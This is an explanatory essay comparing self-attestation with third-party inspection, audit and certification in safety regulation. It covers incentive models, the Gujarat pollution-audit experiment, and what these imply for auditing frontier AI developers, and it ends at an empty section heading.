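# Third-party inspection and certification versus self-attestation in safety regulation, and what they offer for auditing AI developers

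## Self-attestation, inspection, audit and certification defined

Safety regulation sets requirements for products, workplaces and industrial sites, and includes some way of finding out whether companies meet them. A regulator that limits the lead in toy paint, for example, has to find out whether each toymaker complies. It can accept the company's own statement without any outside check, which is self-attestation. Or it can require a check by a government inspector, a private auditor whom the toymaker hires, or a private auditor whom the regulator assigns. Regulators of food, medical devices, aircraft, nuclear reactors and banks have chosen different methods, and often combine them. The same choice now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

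Accepting a company's word is an ordinary regulatory tool and need not be a lapse. ACUS's *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, treats self-assessment as adequate for some purposes and ties the choice to risk: the more harm a breach could do, the more rigor and independence the check needs. Agencies turn to private checkers largely because the companies and products they oversee multiply while their own resources do not. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, examined eight such programs at six federal agencies, covering matters from imported food to energy-efficiency labels. In six of the eight, a company that wanted to show compliance had no choice but to hire a third party. (ACUS drew its recommendation from McAllister's research, so the two are not separate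 witnesses.)

### Who does the checking

The usual terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the international standards organizations ISO and IEC that classifies checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks itself or its own product, as when a toaster maker tests its toasters and declares them safe. In a second-party assessment, the checker has an interest as a user, as when a supermarket sends staff to look over a farm before buying its lettuce. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest. One example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization. McAllister recounts that by the early 1920s its label went onto more than 500 million products a year.

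Whether an assessment is first-party or third-party depends on who controls the assessor. An outside consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. The definition of a third party does not exclude assessors paid by the company they assess, and this is the general arrangement in the federal programs that ACUS describes. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence (freedom from someone else's control) from impartiality (freedom from bias or conflicts of interest). A certifier whose income depends on the goodwill of the companies it certifies can therefore count as a third party, but may or may not be impartial.

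Sources disagree about where government inspectors belong in this scheme. ISO/IEC lists regulators among the second parties, because they act for consumers and the public. *Learn the Basics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts government in a fourth category. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts government testing institutes as third parties. "Outside check" is probably the safest term to cover both government inspection and private audit, as long as the writer specifies each time which one is meant.

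### What the checker does

An inspection is a direct examination of a site, product or process to look for problems. For example, a health inspector might open a restaurant's refrigerator and put a thermometer in the chicken. Under the ISO/IEC definition, inspectors may check against detailed requirements, such as a temperature limit, or use professional judgment to apply general ones, such as a clean kitchen.

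An audit is more closely tied to set criteria. The auditor gathers information, compares it with requirements set beforehand, and reports a conclusion, as when an accountant checks a charity's books against its bank statements. Audits can include site visits, but much of the work is usually reviewing records and procedures. Working from set criteria makes audits repeatable, but it also creates their characteristic weakness, which is that an auditor can complete a checklist and miss a hazard that isn't on it. McAllister lists this "box-ticking" among the standing doubts about private auditing, along with bias and competence.

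Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, site or management system meets a standard. A kosher symbol on a packet is an example. By 1970 the Orthodox Union, which runs the best-known kosher scheme in the United States, had more than 750 supervisors certifying over 2,500 products for 475 companies. McAllister defines certification as including surveillance, meaning repeated checks for as long as the certificate stands. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards, says only that certification "often involves" surveillance. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs to know when the last check took place. ISO/IEC also notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself create contractual or other legal guarantees.

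Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor, laboratory or certifier is competent to do its job. The laboratory that analyzes a patient's blood sample, for example, is often accredited. In health care, the word also means certification of a hospital.

A performance indicator is a number tracked over time as a sign of safety. Many factories post at the gate the number of days since the last injury, and nuclear operators count unplanned reactor shutdowns. The company usually does the counting itself, in which case the indicator is a form of self-attestation, even though it looks more objective than a statement. A low injury count can result from safe work or from supervisors discouraging people from reporting injuries. The risk of a misleading number grows once a regulator attaches rewards or penalties to it, because managers then have a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest.

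### Five features that distinguish regimes

A program's name is less informative than who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, who learns the result, and what happens after a failure. Two programs called "third-party audit" can give the auditor quite different reasons to be honest. The table shows the typical arrangements in four regimes, though real programs often mix them.

| Regime | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who learns the result | What follows a failure |
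|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | No outside checker | The company | Everything, but managers decide where staff look | Whomever the company tells | Often nothing, until an accident or complaint |
| Auditee-pays certification | The company, often from an accredited list | The company | What the standard and the contract allow | The company; outsiders see the certificate | The certifier withholds or withdraws the certificate |
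| Regulator-assigned audit | The regulator | A common fund, or the company at a fixed fee | What the regulator's rules allow | The regulator, directly | The regulator can penalize the company |
| Resident government inspector | The agency | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | Daily operations and records | The agency, and often the public | The agency can order changes or a shutdown |

A company that picks its own checker can also drop one who proves strict. As partial remedies that leave the choice with the company, ACUS suggests requiring third parties to disclose conflicts of interest, or requiring companies to switch to a different third party after a set number of assessments. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The money could instead come from insurers, a pool that a regulator administers,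 or an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any of these yet because so little evidence exists on how they perform. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is among the few pieces of evidence they cite.

Auditors' access deserves as much attention as their pay. McAllister cites an observer of garment-factory audits in Asia who found that a major auditing firm's staff made short visits and did too little interviewing and inspection to learn what was going on. The AI equivalent is black-box access, where an outsider can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings. Even an honest, unpaid auditor could miss a great deal with only this access.

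The standards that govern private assessors may require them to keep findings confidential, so an agency that wants to see unfavorable findings may have to write its own reporting rules. ACUS mentions requiring assessors to send results directly to the agency. Agencies also generally keep the power to enforce, so the private body performs a technical task and the regulator decides how to respond to the result. An agency can also suspend or remove a third party that breaks the program's rules. To detect such violations, the agency needs independent evidence, which it can get, for instance, by buying products off the shelf and testing them. A backcheck is a repeat measurement by a separate body to test whether an auditor's report was accurate.

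Self-declaration and outside checking overlap in practice. According to ANSI, US regulations may require a supplier to support its own declaration of conformity with independent laboratory tests. In that case the supplier signs the declaration, but an outside laboratory provides some of the evidence for it.

### Government inspectors and private auditors

Government inspectors and private auditors both come from outside the company, but they work under different pressures. A private auditor paid by the company it audits has to win the next contract. Strictness can lose clients, and price competition pushes auditors toward shorter visits. Concern for their reputation counters these pressures, but only if the people relying on the audits can tell good ones from bad. A government inspector earns the same salary whether or not the company is pleased, and usually has a legal right of entry and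 the backing of penalties. But agencies run short of staff and may answer to politicians who favor the industry, and inspectors may hope to work for the companies one day.

Brundage and colleagues argue that, on balance, private auditors should audit frontier AI under public supervision. They think most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, and that giving the state both regulation and auditing would concentrate power. They want government to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones, as happens in financial auditing. The argument about expertise seems to me too little tested to support their whole case, since the British and American government institutes already test models before release and, by the paper's own account, have found problems that developers then fixed. It also matters that many of the paper's authors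 work for organizations that evaluate AI systems or certify products.

Government inspectors and private certifiers have different incentives, so evidence about one is only a limited guide to the other. A trial might find that visits from a labor inspectorate reduce injuries, but those visits are backed by fines. A certifier who can only withhold a certificate may not have the same effect. Similarly, a scandal in which auditors paid by a factory's owner passed a dangerous factory is weak evidence against government inspection, because a government inspector's income doesn't depend on the owner.

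### What AI developers publish

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, weaknesses and test results. Some also publish risk reports, which set out how dangerous the company judges its models to be and why. All of these are self-attestations unless someone outside the company verifies them, because the developer chooses the tests, writes up the results and decides what to leave out. They may still be accurate, and a developer's staff may well understand its models better than anyone else does, but the reader has only the company's word. System cards often cite outside evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues, surveying practice as of December 2025, found that some cards didn't name the evaluators, many details of method were missing, and the contracts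 were rarely public. ISO/IEC reserves "verification" for claims about past events and results, and uses "validation" for checking whether a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor can therefore verify a test score in a system card, but can only judge whether a framework's promise about a future model is plausible until that model exists. Outside review of such documents has begun, with the evaluation organization METR reviewing a risk report by the developer Anthropic, and Illinois has written an audit duty for developers into law.

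### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have several kinds of evidence on whether outside checks improve safety. They can use economic theory to work out when an auditor has reason to tell the truth, given who pays and who might find out, but not to predict how large the effect will be in a real industry. They can measure that effect with randomized trials. If they assign inspections or auditing rules at random, a later difference between the groups is hard to attribute to anything else, at least for the place and kind of check they studied.

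Most certification schemes have never had a trial of this sort, so researchers compare certified facilities with uncertified ones. These comparisons are prone to selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who joined them rather than from what joining did. For example, careful factories may be more likely to apply for certificates. Following the same factories before and after certification helps, but if a factory replaces old machinery in the year it seeks a certificate, researchers can still mistake the effect of the new machinery for the effect of certification. Auditors' records can show whether findings vary with who pays for or conducts the visit, but not which auditor was right.

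Comparisons of companies' reports with independent records, such as injury logs with hospital or compensation files, bear most directly on self-attestation. They can show how much goes unreported, but not whether an inspector would have caught it. Case histories of disasters at certified sites can trace how a check failed, but they are little help in estimating how often checks fail, because nobody writes case histories of factories that an auditor made safer.

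The outcome a study measures also matters. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which auditing made companies' claims more credible to outsiders. A company benefits from credibility whether or not its factory has become safer, so injuries, emissions and defects are better measures where researchers can get them. For AI developers, the record still consists mostly of what assessors were allowed to see and what they reported. There are too few companies, over too few years, for a comparison of accident rates to mean much.

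## What economic theory predicts about outside checks

Economists predict the effect of outside checks by working out what a company or an auditor gains by cheating and what would change that gain. Most of this work builds on *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Economists who later applied Becker's approach to pollution and safety rules treat a fine as one more cost of doing business.

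### When a company complies

Take a factory that the law requires to fit a filter. Let p be the chance that an inspector visits in a given year, d the chance that the visit detects a missing filter, F the penalty, and c the yearly cost of complying. A factory without a filter loses p × d × F in an average year. A company that cares only about money therefore complies when

p × d × F ≥ c

If p is 0.2, d is 0.5, F is $5 million and c is $1 million, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $0.5 million. The company saves $1 million by leaving the filter out, so it does not comply. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the other three held fixed, for the expected penalty to equal the saving.

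| Lever | Now | Needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection (p) | 0.2 | 0.4 | Twice as many visits |
| Chance of detection (d) | 0.5 | 1.0 | Inspectors who never miss the breach |
| Penalty (F) | $5 million | $10 million | A doubled fine |
| Cost of complying (c) | $1 million | $0.5 million | A cheaper filter, or a subsidy |

Smaller changes can also combine. Raising p to 0.3 and d to 0.7 brings the expected penalty to $1.05 million, which is just enough.

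A regulator can double the fine without hiring anyone, but a company with only $8 million can't pay $10 million. Its expected penalty stops at $0.8 million, so it still leaves the filter out. Large fines therefore deter small companies only weakly, along with any company whose accident could do more damage than it could pay for.

Real inspection rates can be far below 0.2. McAllister reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected 6 percent of registered food facilities in 2010. If p were 0.06 and d and c stayed the same, the penalty would have to be about $33 million.

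Detection is easier to overlook, because an inspector who misses a breach files the same report as one who visits a clean site. Heyes (1994) adds that an inspector may find a breach without gathering enough evidence for a penalty. The FDA had this problem with private inspectors of medical-device factories. An official told McAllister that their reports generally could not support enforcement, so the agency had to follow up with its own inspections. In an FDA pilot program on farmed shrimp, agency staff assessed 28 private audits and credited the auditor with recognizing deficiencies in hazard control in only four. A company can also reduce detection (d) by hiding a problem before the inspector arrives, and *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* makes the case for unannounced visits on this basis.

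Under pure self-attestation, p is zero. The company then has to fear only that an accident, a complaint or an employee will expose it.

A company complies if the expected penalty exceeds its cost of complying, and that cost differs between companies in the same industry. Heyes (1998) explains that the gain from tougher enforcement depends mainly on how those costs vary. If they are spread evenly between zero and $2 million, raising the expected penalty from $0.5 million to $1 million increases compliance from 25 to 50 percent. If every company's cost is just above $1 million, the same increase has no effect on compliance.

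### When an auditor tells the truth

Now let a private auditor do the checking. It has found that the filter is missing and must decide whether to say so. Let R be the value of keeping the client, q the chance that someone catches a false report, and L what the auditor then loses in fines, lawsuits, accreditation and other clients. The auditor reports truthfully when

q × L ≥ R

With R at $2 million and L at $10 million, q has to be at least 0.2. If only one false report in ten comes to light, the auditor expects to lose $1 million by lying and $2 million by telling the truth, so it lies. A regulator can raise q by ordering backchecks, but those can miss false reports too. If each backcheck has an even chance of exposing a false report, the regulator has to recheck 40 percent of reports to get q to 0.2.

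McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, finds the same weighing of gains against losses in research on financial auditing, where auditors are rewarded immediately for pleasing a client but punished late, if ever. An auditor that discounts the future at 10 percent a year values a $10 million loss five years away at about $6.2 million, which raises the required q from 0.2 to 0.32. If the client also buys consulting worth $3 million to the auditor, R rises to $5 million and q has to reach 0.5, even without discounting.

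If the regulator instead assigns the auditor and the company cannot dismiss it, R shrinks to whatever else the auditor hopes to get from the company, such as later consulting work. If that is worth $200,000, a q of 0.02 is enough, and if it is worth nothing, the auditor has no reason to lie. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors tested a package of changes based on this reasoning.

California's air regulator requires private verification of greenhouse gas reports. It lets companies choose their verifiers but tries to shrink R in other ways. According to McAllister, verifiers may point out weaknesses but not advise on fixing them, and a company must change its verification firm at least every six years. If the work brings in $400,000 a year, the future fees a firm could lose fall from $2 million in its first year to zero in its sixth. Some scholars of financial auditing object that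 rotation lowers audit quality, which seems plausible because each new auditor has to learn the client's business from scratch.

An auditor's honesty also affects whether the company complies. Suppose a private auditor visits every year, so that p is 1, and reports a share h of the breaches it detects. The expected penalty is then 1 × 0.5 × h × $5 million, which reaches the $1 million cost of complying when h is 0.4. An annual audit by a fairly dishonest auditor can therefore deter more than an honest government inspector who comes every five years, but it deters less if h falls below 0.2. Private certifiers often do visit more frequently. Underwriters Laboratories inspects factories at least four times a year, partly because visits bring in fees, according to an essay on private certification in The Regulatory Review.

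### The effort of looking

The honesty condition assumes the auditor already knows about the missing filter, so it leaves out the effort of finding it. An auditor on a fixed fee makes more profit by looking less, and one that hasn't looked can truthfully report that it found nothing. Assigning auditors doesn't solve this, because an auditor with no reason to lie may still have no reason to climb onto the roof and look. On the short garment-factory visits that McAllister describes, auditors spent only 30 to 45 minutes on the factory floor.

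A regulator that wants auditors to look carefully has to penalize them for missing breaches as well as for making false statements. Suppose a thorough visit costs the auditor $30,000 more than a quick one, and in one factory out of ten it reveals a breach that the quick one would miss. If backcheckers re-examine one factory in five and miss nothing, a careless auditor has a 2 percent chance of being caught on each visit (0.1 × 0.2). The penalty has to be at least $1.5 million to outweigh the $30,000 saved. If only one factory in a thousand has such a breach, the penalty has to be at least $150 million. Auditors therefore have the least reason to look hard for the rarest breaches, which in many industries are the most serious.

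A regulator can also prescribe the verifier's effort directly. California required a site visit, a sampling plan that ranked emissions sources by size and uncertainty, and a review by a second senior verifier who had not taken part in the visit. The regulator audited all its verification bodies in 2010 and concluded that almost all did high-quality work, although it was evaluating a program it had designed itself.

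Some auditors believe the false reports they file. McAllister draws on research showing that auditors who depend on a client tend to read ambiguous evidence in the client's favor without noticing. The threat of losing $10 million does little to deter an auditor who believes his report is true.

### Bribes

A company can bribe even an auditor that doesn't depend on it for business. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modeled shareholders who use an auditor to check a manager who knows more than they do. The auditor is useful only if it has good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But the manager may also offer a larger bribe when the punishment is heavier. Maximum deterrence is therefore not the best policy in their model, even when punishments have no upper limit and auditing costs nothing.

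The factory example, which is much simpler than their model, shows roughly why. If R is zero, L is $10 million and q is 0.2, the auditor wants at least $2 million to keep quiet. The company faces a $5 million penalty if the auditor reports the breach and only a 20 percent chance of it otherwise, so silence is worth up to $4 million to the company. Any bribe between $2 million and $4 million leaves both better off, and q would have to reach one third to prevent a deal. Doubling the penalty to $10 million, which was enough to make the company comply when the inspector was honest, makes silence worth more, so q would have to reach one half.

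Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but are assumed not to collude. That assumption fits a backchecker on a government salary better than a firm that depends on its clients' fees.

Preventing every bribe may cost too much. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers an employer that can't tell which of its auditors are honest. To make bribes unattractive, the employer has to reward every auditor for refusing them, including those who would have refused anyway. If five auditors in a hundred are corruptible, it may be cheaper to tolerate bribery among those five and accept weaker deterrence. That trade-off is reasonable when a missed breach would lose a little money, but not when it could kill hundreds of people.

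### Uninformative certificates and favorable ratings

A certifier can also leave the public uninformed without lying or taking bribes. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a monopoly certifier that can measure quality perfectly and decides how much to publish. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, evenly distributed, and only the sellers know their quality. If the certifier charges $50 and publishes exact scores, sellers of products worth less than $50 won't pay. If it certifies everyone and publishes only the word "certified," buyers value a certified product at the average, $50, and assume an uncertified one is worthless. Every seller is then willing to pay up to $50 for the label, even though buyers learn almost nothing from it.

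McAllister notes a similar pattern in practice, where clients often receive a detailed report and outsiders a bland pass or fail.

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), however, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model bond-rating agencies and find that competition can make the market work worse, because it gives bond issuers more ratings to choose from. In their model, agencies win business by understating risk, issuers buy only the most favorable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Inflated ratings are more likely in booms, when more investors are trusting and agencies risk less damage to their reputations.

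Shopping around for auditors does harm even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has an even chance of overlooking the missing filter, independently of the others. A company that hires three and shows the regulator only the best report will have a clean report to show 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). This lowers d in the compliance condition from 0.5 to 0.125. If the regulator sees all three reports, the same audits give it an 87.5 percent chance of learning about the breach.

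Competition among certifiers is most likely to help where buyers insist on a strict label, such as the Underwriters Laboratories mark. If a company can satisfy a regulator with any accredited certificate, certifiers will tend to compete on price and leniency.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers have a reason to look for dangers, because they lose money when they miss one they have insured. *Third-Party Inspection as an Alternative to Command and Control Regulation* (2002), by Kunreuther, McNulty and Kang, builds a proposal on this incentive for American plants that handle dangerous chemicals and must prepare risk management plans under Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. Private inspectors would check the plants, safer plants would get better insurance terms, and the EPA could concentrate on the rest. Suppose an agency can visit 20 of 100 plants, so that p is 0.2. If 60 plants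 earn certificates and the agency makes all 20 visits to the other 40, p rises to 0.5 for those 40. Their expected penalty becomes $1.25 million, and they comply too. The arrangement fails if the certificates are unsound, because the agency no longer visits the plants that hold them.

Steam boilers provide a precedent for safety inspection by insurers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, insured boilers and sent engineers to examine them, and many states came to accept insurers' inspections as meeting their legal requirements. If a careful inspection costs $5,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a $20 million claim by one in a thousand, it saves the insurer $20,000 a year in expected claims, so the insurer has good reason to pay for it.

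But an insurer cares about the claims it pays, which match the public's losses only in some cases. They match fairly well for boilers, because an explosion is sudden, everyone knows whose boiler it was, and the damage is usually within the policy's limit. If an accident does $500 million of damage and the policy pays at most $20 million, the insurer bears no more than 4 percent of the loss. A disease that appears twenty years after exposure may never lead to a claim, because the victims can't prove the cause. An insurer can also protect itself without making anyone safer, by excluding a hazard from the policy or raising the premium. And where an accident has never happened, the insurer has no claims history to use in setting a discount for a good inspection.

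### McAllister's conditions

McAllister says that for third-party verification to succeed, the standard should be measurable and, where possible, a number, such as a limit on the lead in a toy rather than a requirement for a "good safety culture". It helps if private laboratories already test to the same standard, and if some production is abroad, where government inspectors can't go. The agency needs enough money and staff to approve the checkers, watch them at work and punish bad ones. She considers third-party programs less suitable where a breach would endanger health or safety, because the agency gives up some control and a sufficiently strict program may cost more than direct inspection. Yet Congress required several of them for such hazards in food, medical devices and children's products, because the agencies couldn't do enough inspecting or testing themselves.

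The Federal Communications Commission's program for approving telecommunications equipment fits McAllister's conditions well. Applications rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 13,645 in 2011, when private certifiers handled nearly all of them, and the agency's staff for the work stayed at seven to ten people. The EPA considered private verifiers for greenhouse gas reports but rejected them because it expected to have to approve and police the verifiers and still recheck their work for consistency. It chose automated data checks and occasional site audits instead, although California had chosen private verifiers for much the same kind of report. McAllister based her conditions on program documents and twenty interviews, so they are informed judgments about design, not measurements of how much safety improved.

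### Indicators tied to rewards

The same kind of arithmetic explains why managers game an indicator once a reward depends on it. Suppose a manager can prevent an injury for $20,000, or talk an injured worker out of reporting it at a cost to himself of $1,000 in effort and risk. Without a reward, he has little reason to tamper with the log. If he is offered $5,000 for each recorded injury fewer than last year, he loses $15,000 on every injury he prevents and gains $4,000 on every one he conceals. Recorded injuries then fall while actual injuries stay the same. A $25,000 reward makes prevention profitable too, but concealment is still more profitable. The regulator can deter concealment by checking the log if the penalty multiplied by the chance of catching a concealed injury exceeds the gain from hiding it.

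A manager can also do harm without falsifying anything. Holmström and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), modeled workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A strong reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest, so a flat salary can work better. A manager whose bonus depends on minor injuries may spend his time fixing slippery floors and neglect the pressure valves, which won't affect the injury count until one fails.

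### What the models assume

Most of these models assume that companies calculate their chances of being caught and act accordingly. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* describes the deterrence approach as a way to make the law serve the interests of people who have no moral reason to obey it. Real companies often comply even though inspections are rare. One proposed explanation is that a company caught once faces more frequent inspections and heavier fines afterward, so a breach costs more than the immediate fine. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this in a laboratory by moving participants between a lenient and a strict inspection group according to their compliance record. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning explained the difference. A threshold such as q = 0.2 is therefore better read as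 a guide to the direction in which behavior will change than as the point at which every auditor becomes honest.

Inspections and fines are also less interchangeable than the formula implies. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that, in the industry they studied, one more inspection affected compliance much less than one more fine. Perhaps companies learn more about a regulator's intentions from a fine than from an inspection. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that plants belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

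The models also don't provide values for d or q, and a regulator won't know them until someone rechecks a good sample of sites and reports. The models predict compliance, which prevents accidents only as far as the rules cover the hazards.

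## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, in addition to the existing inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. This system was later used for probably the most direct test of whether auditors report more honestly when the company they audit can't choose or pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile plants.

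### The old system

Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which sent a team for about a day in each of three seasons. The team measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney gas, and the firm reported the readings to the plant and the regulator. The system had some safeguards. Team members needed degrees in relevant sciences, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed an inaccurate report.

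These rules gave auditors a strong incentive to please the plant so they could win its next contract. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mainly as a formality. Plant owners then asked the court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator wasn't acting on the reports, but they lost.

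### The four-part reform

Just before the 2009 audits, the researchers used a lottery to assign 633 apparently eligible plants to either a reformed system or the old one. They then removed the plants that turned out to be ineligible, using the same criteria for both groups, which left 233 plants under the reformed system and 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
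| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, a flat $900 in 2009 |
| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20 percent |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From 2010, $1,050 per audit for the most accurate half of auditors, $800 for the next quarter and $700 for the least accurate quarter |

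Random assignment reduced what an auditor could gain by pleasing the plant (R), and backchecks raised the chance of exposure (q). The higher fee mostly made honest work affordable. It was $420 above the old average, but measuring properly cost about $520 more than inventing the readings, so an honest auditor under the reform typically made no more profit than a dishonest one had before.

The engineering colleges audited a different class of plant, so none of the plants they rechecked were their clients. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. This exposed auditors who skipped the sampling as well as those who lied about the results, since an auditor without samples would have had to guess the college's readings.

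### False readings just below the limit

In the last audit season of 2010, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers didn't warn the auditors about these visits or pass the results to the regulator.

The gap was widest for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors working under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, but the backcheckers found that only 41 percent did. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backcheckers'.

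The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the backcheck readings didn't. Both would have clustered there if the cause were innocent, such as plants cutting emissions only as far as they must or the regulator setting the limit at a level that most plants narrowly meet. The backcheckers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so the most likely explanation is that many of them wrote down a number just under the limit without measuring anything.

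Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their filters for the day, which might account for part of the gap. But that doesn't explain the cluster well, and plants under the reform had the same advance notice.

Across all eight pollutants, the backcheckers found 56 percent of readings at old-system plants within the limit, while auditors reported about 84 percent. Roughly 29 in every 100 readings were therefore false passes. This figure may not be exact for all old-system plants, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the reform.

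Under the reform, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The standard error was 4 points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 15 to 31 points. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, auditors under the reform still put 39 percent of readings in the band just below the limit, while backcheckers found 14 percent there.

Only 64 to 74 percent of plants in either group submitted an audit in a given year, although the law required one. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to represent all the plants, the estimated fall in false passes shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, still a large effect.

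### The effect on pollution

The researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits. To combine pollutants with different units, they expressed each reading in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings of that pollutant vary.

| Outcome in 2011 | Difference under the reform | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | −0.211 standard deviations | 0.099 |
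| Water pollutants | −0.300 standard deviations | 0.159 |
| Air pollutants | −0.053 standard deviations | 0.057 |
| Share of readings within the limit | +2.7 percentage points | 2.7 |

The overall fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4 standard deviations. Biochemical oxygen demand, for example, measures how much oxygen the waste in water will use up. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere, its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter, so a fall of 0.211 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter. The legal limit is 30. A separate report to the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives averages for this measure of about 300 milligrams per liter under the old system and 150 under the reform.

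J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, says that plants cut air and water pollutants by 28 percent. That figure combines the two, and the estimated fall in air pollutants alone is too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many were still over the limit afterward. The regulator's penalties help explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

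A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the estimated difference. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks the estimated fall in pollution to 0.114 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.058. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants also had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants. Their argument seems reasonable, but the size of the fall in pollution is still much less certain than the improvement in auditors' honesty.

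The same caution applies to their estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They valued the benefits using the charges that China and Colombia levy on each pollutant. The report to the funder attributes $4,537 of the benefit to a fall in airborne particulates, but the journal article finds no clear fall in air pollution overall. The report concludes that the reform may have produced no net gain.

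### Which parts mattered

A lottery decided which plants came under the reform, so differences between careful and careless owners are unlikely to explain the results. Before the reform, plants in the two groups were similar in size, fuel and past penalties. Fewer plants under the reform had one type of air filter (24 percent against 34 percent), but that would tend to make them look dirtier.

But every plant under the reform got the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. Even with backchecks, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor work if plants could still choose their auditors, and an auditor paid a higher fee could take it without doing better work if nobody checked the readings.

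The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the reform, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the reform rose by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the other group (standard error 0.092). Actual pollution at these plants seems to have been falling, so the rise probably reflects more candid reporting. This evidence is weaker than that from the lottery, because two other things changed at about the same time. Auditors learned their first-year accuracy scores, and a new random draw matched them with plants. Either change could have contributed to the rise.

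The first three parts evidently had some effect without the bonus, since auditors reported more pollution at plants under the reform starting in the first season of 2009. But the 80 percent fall in false passes was measured at the end of the second year, when all four parts were in place, so it doesn't show the effect of random assignment alone.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in 2009, and fifteen did in 2010. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reform. The reform therefore didn't get its results just by attracting more honest firms. The extra income didn't make firms more honest in general either, because they had the same income when they audited plants under the old system. A direct comparison of these firms' reports with backchecks supports the same conclusion,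 but it is too imprecise to be convincing by itself.

This comparison also bears on the worry that auditors favor their clients without noticing. The auditors' readings changed with the terms of their contracts, whether or not they were aware of any bias. But a laboratory reading leaves little room for charitable interpretation, so the result is less reassuring about audits that depend on judgment.

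Backchecks may also work without the other reforms. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck at one of their clients reported more accurately at plants under the old system, which still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, a regulator could make audits more accurate by ordering backchecks, without taking away companies' choice of auditor.

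### How far the result travels

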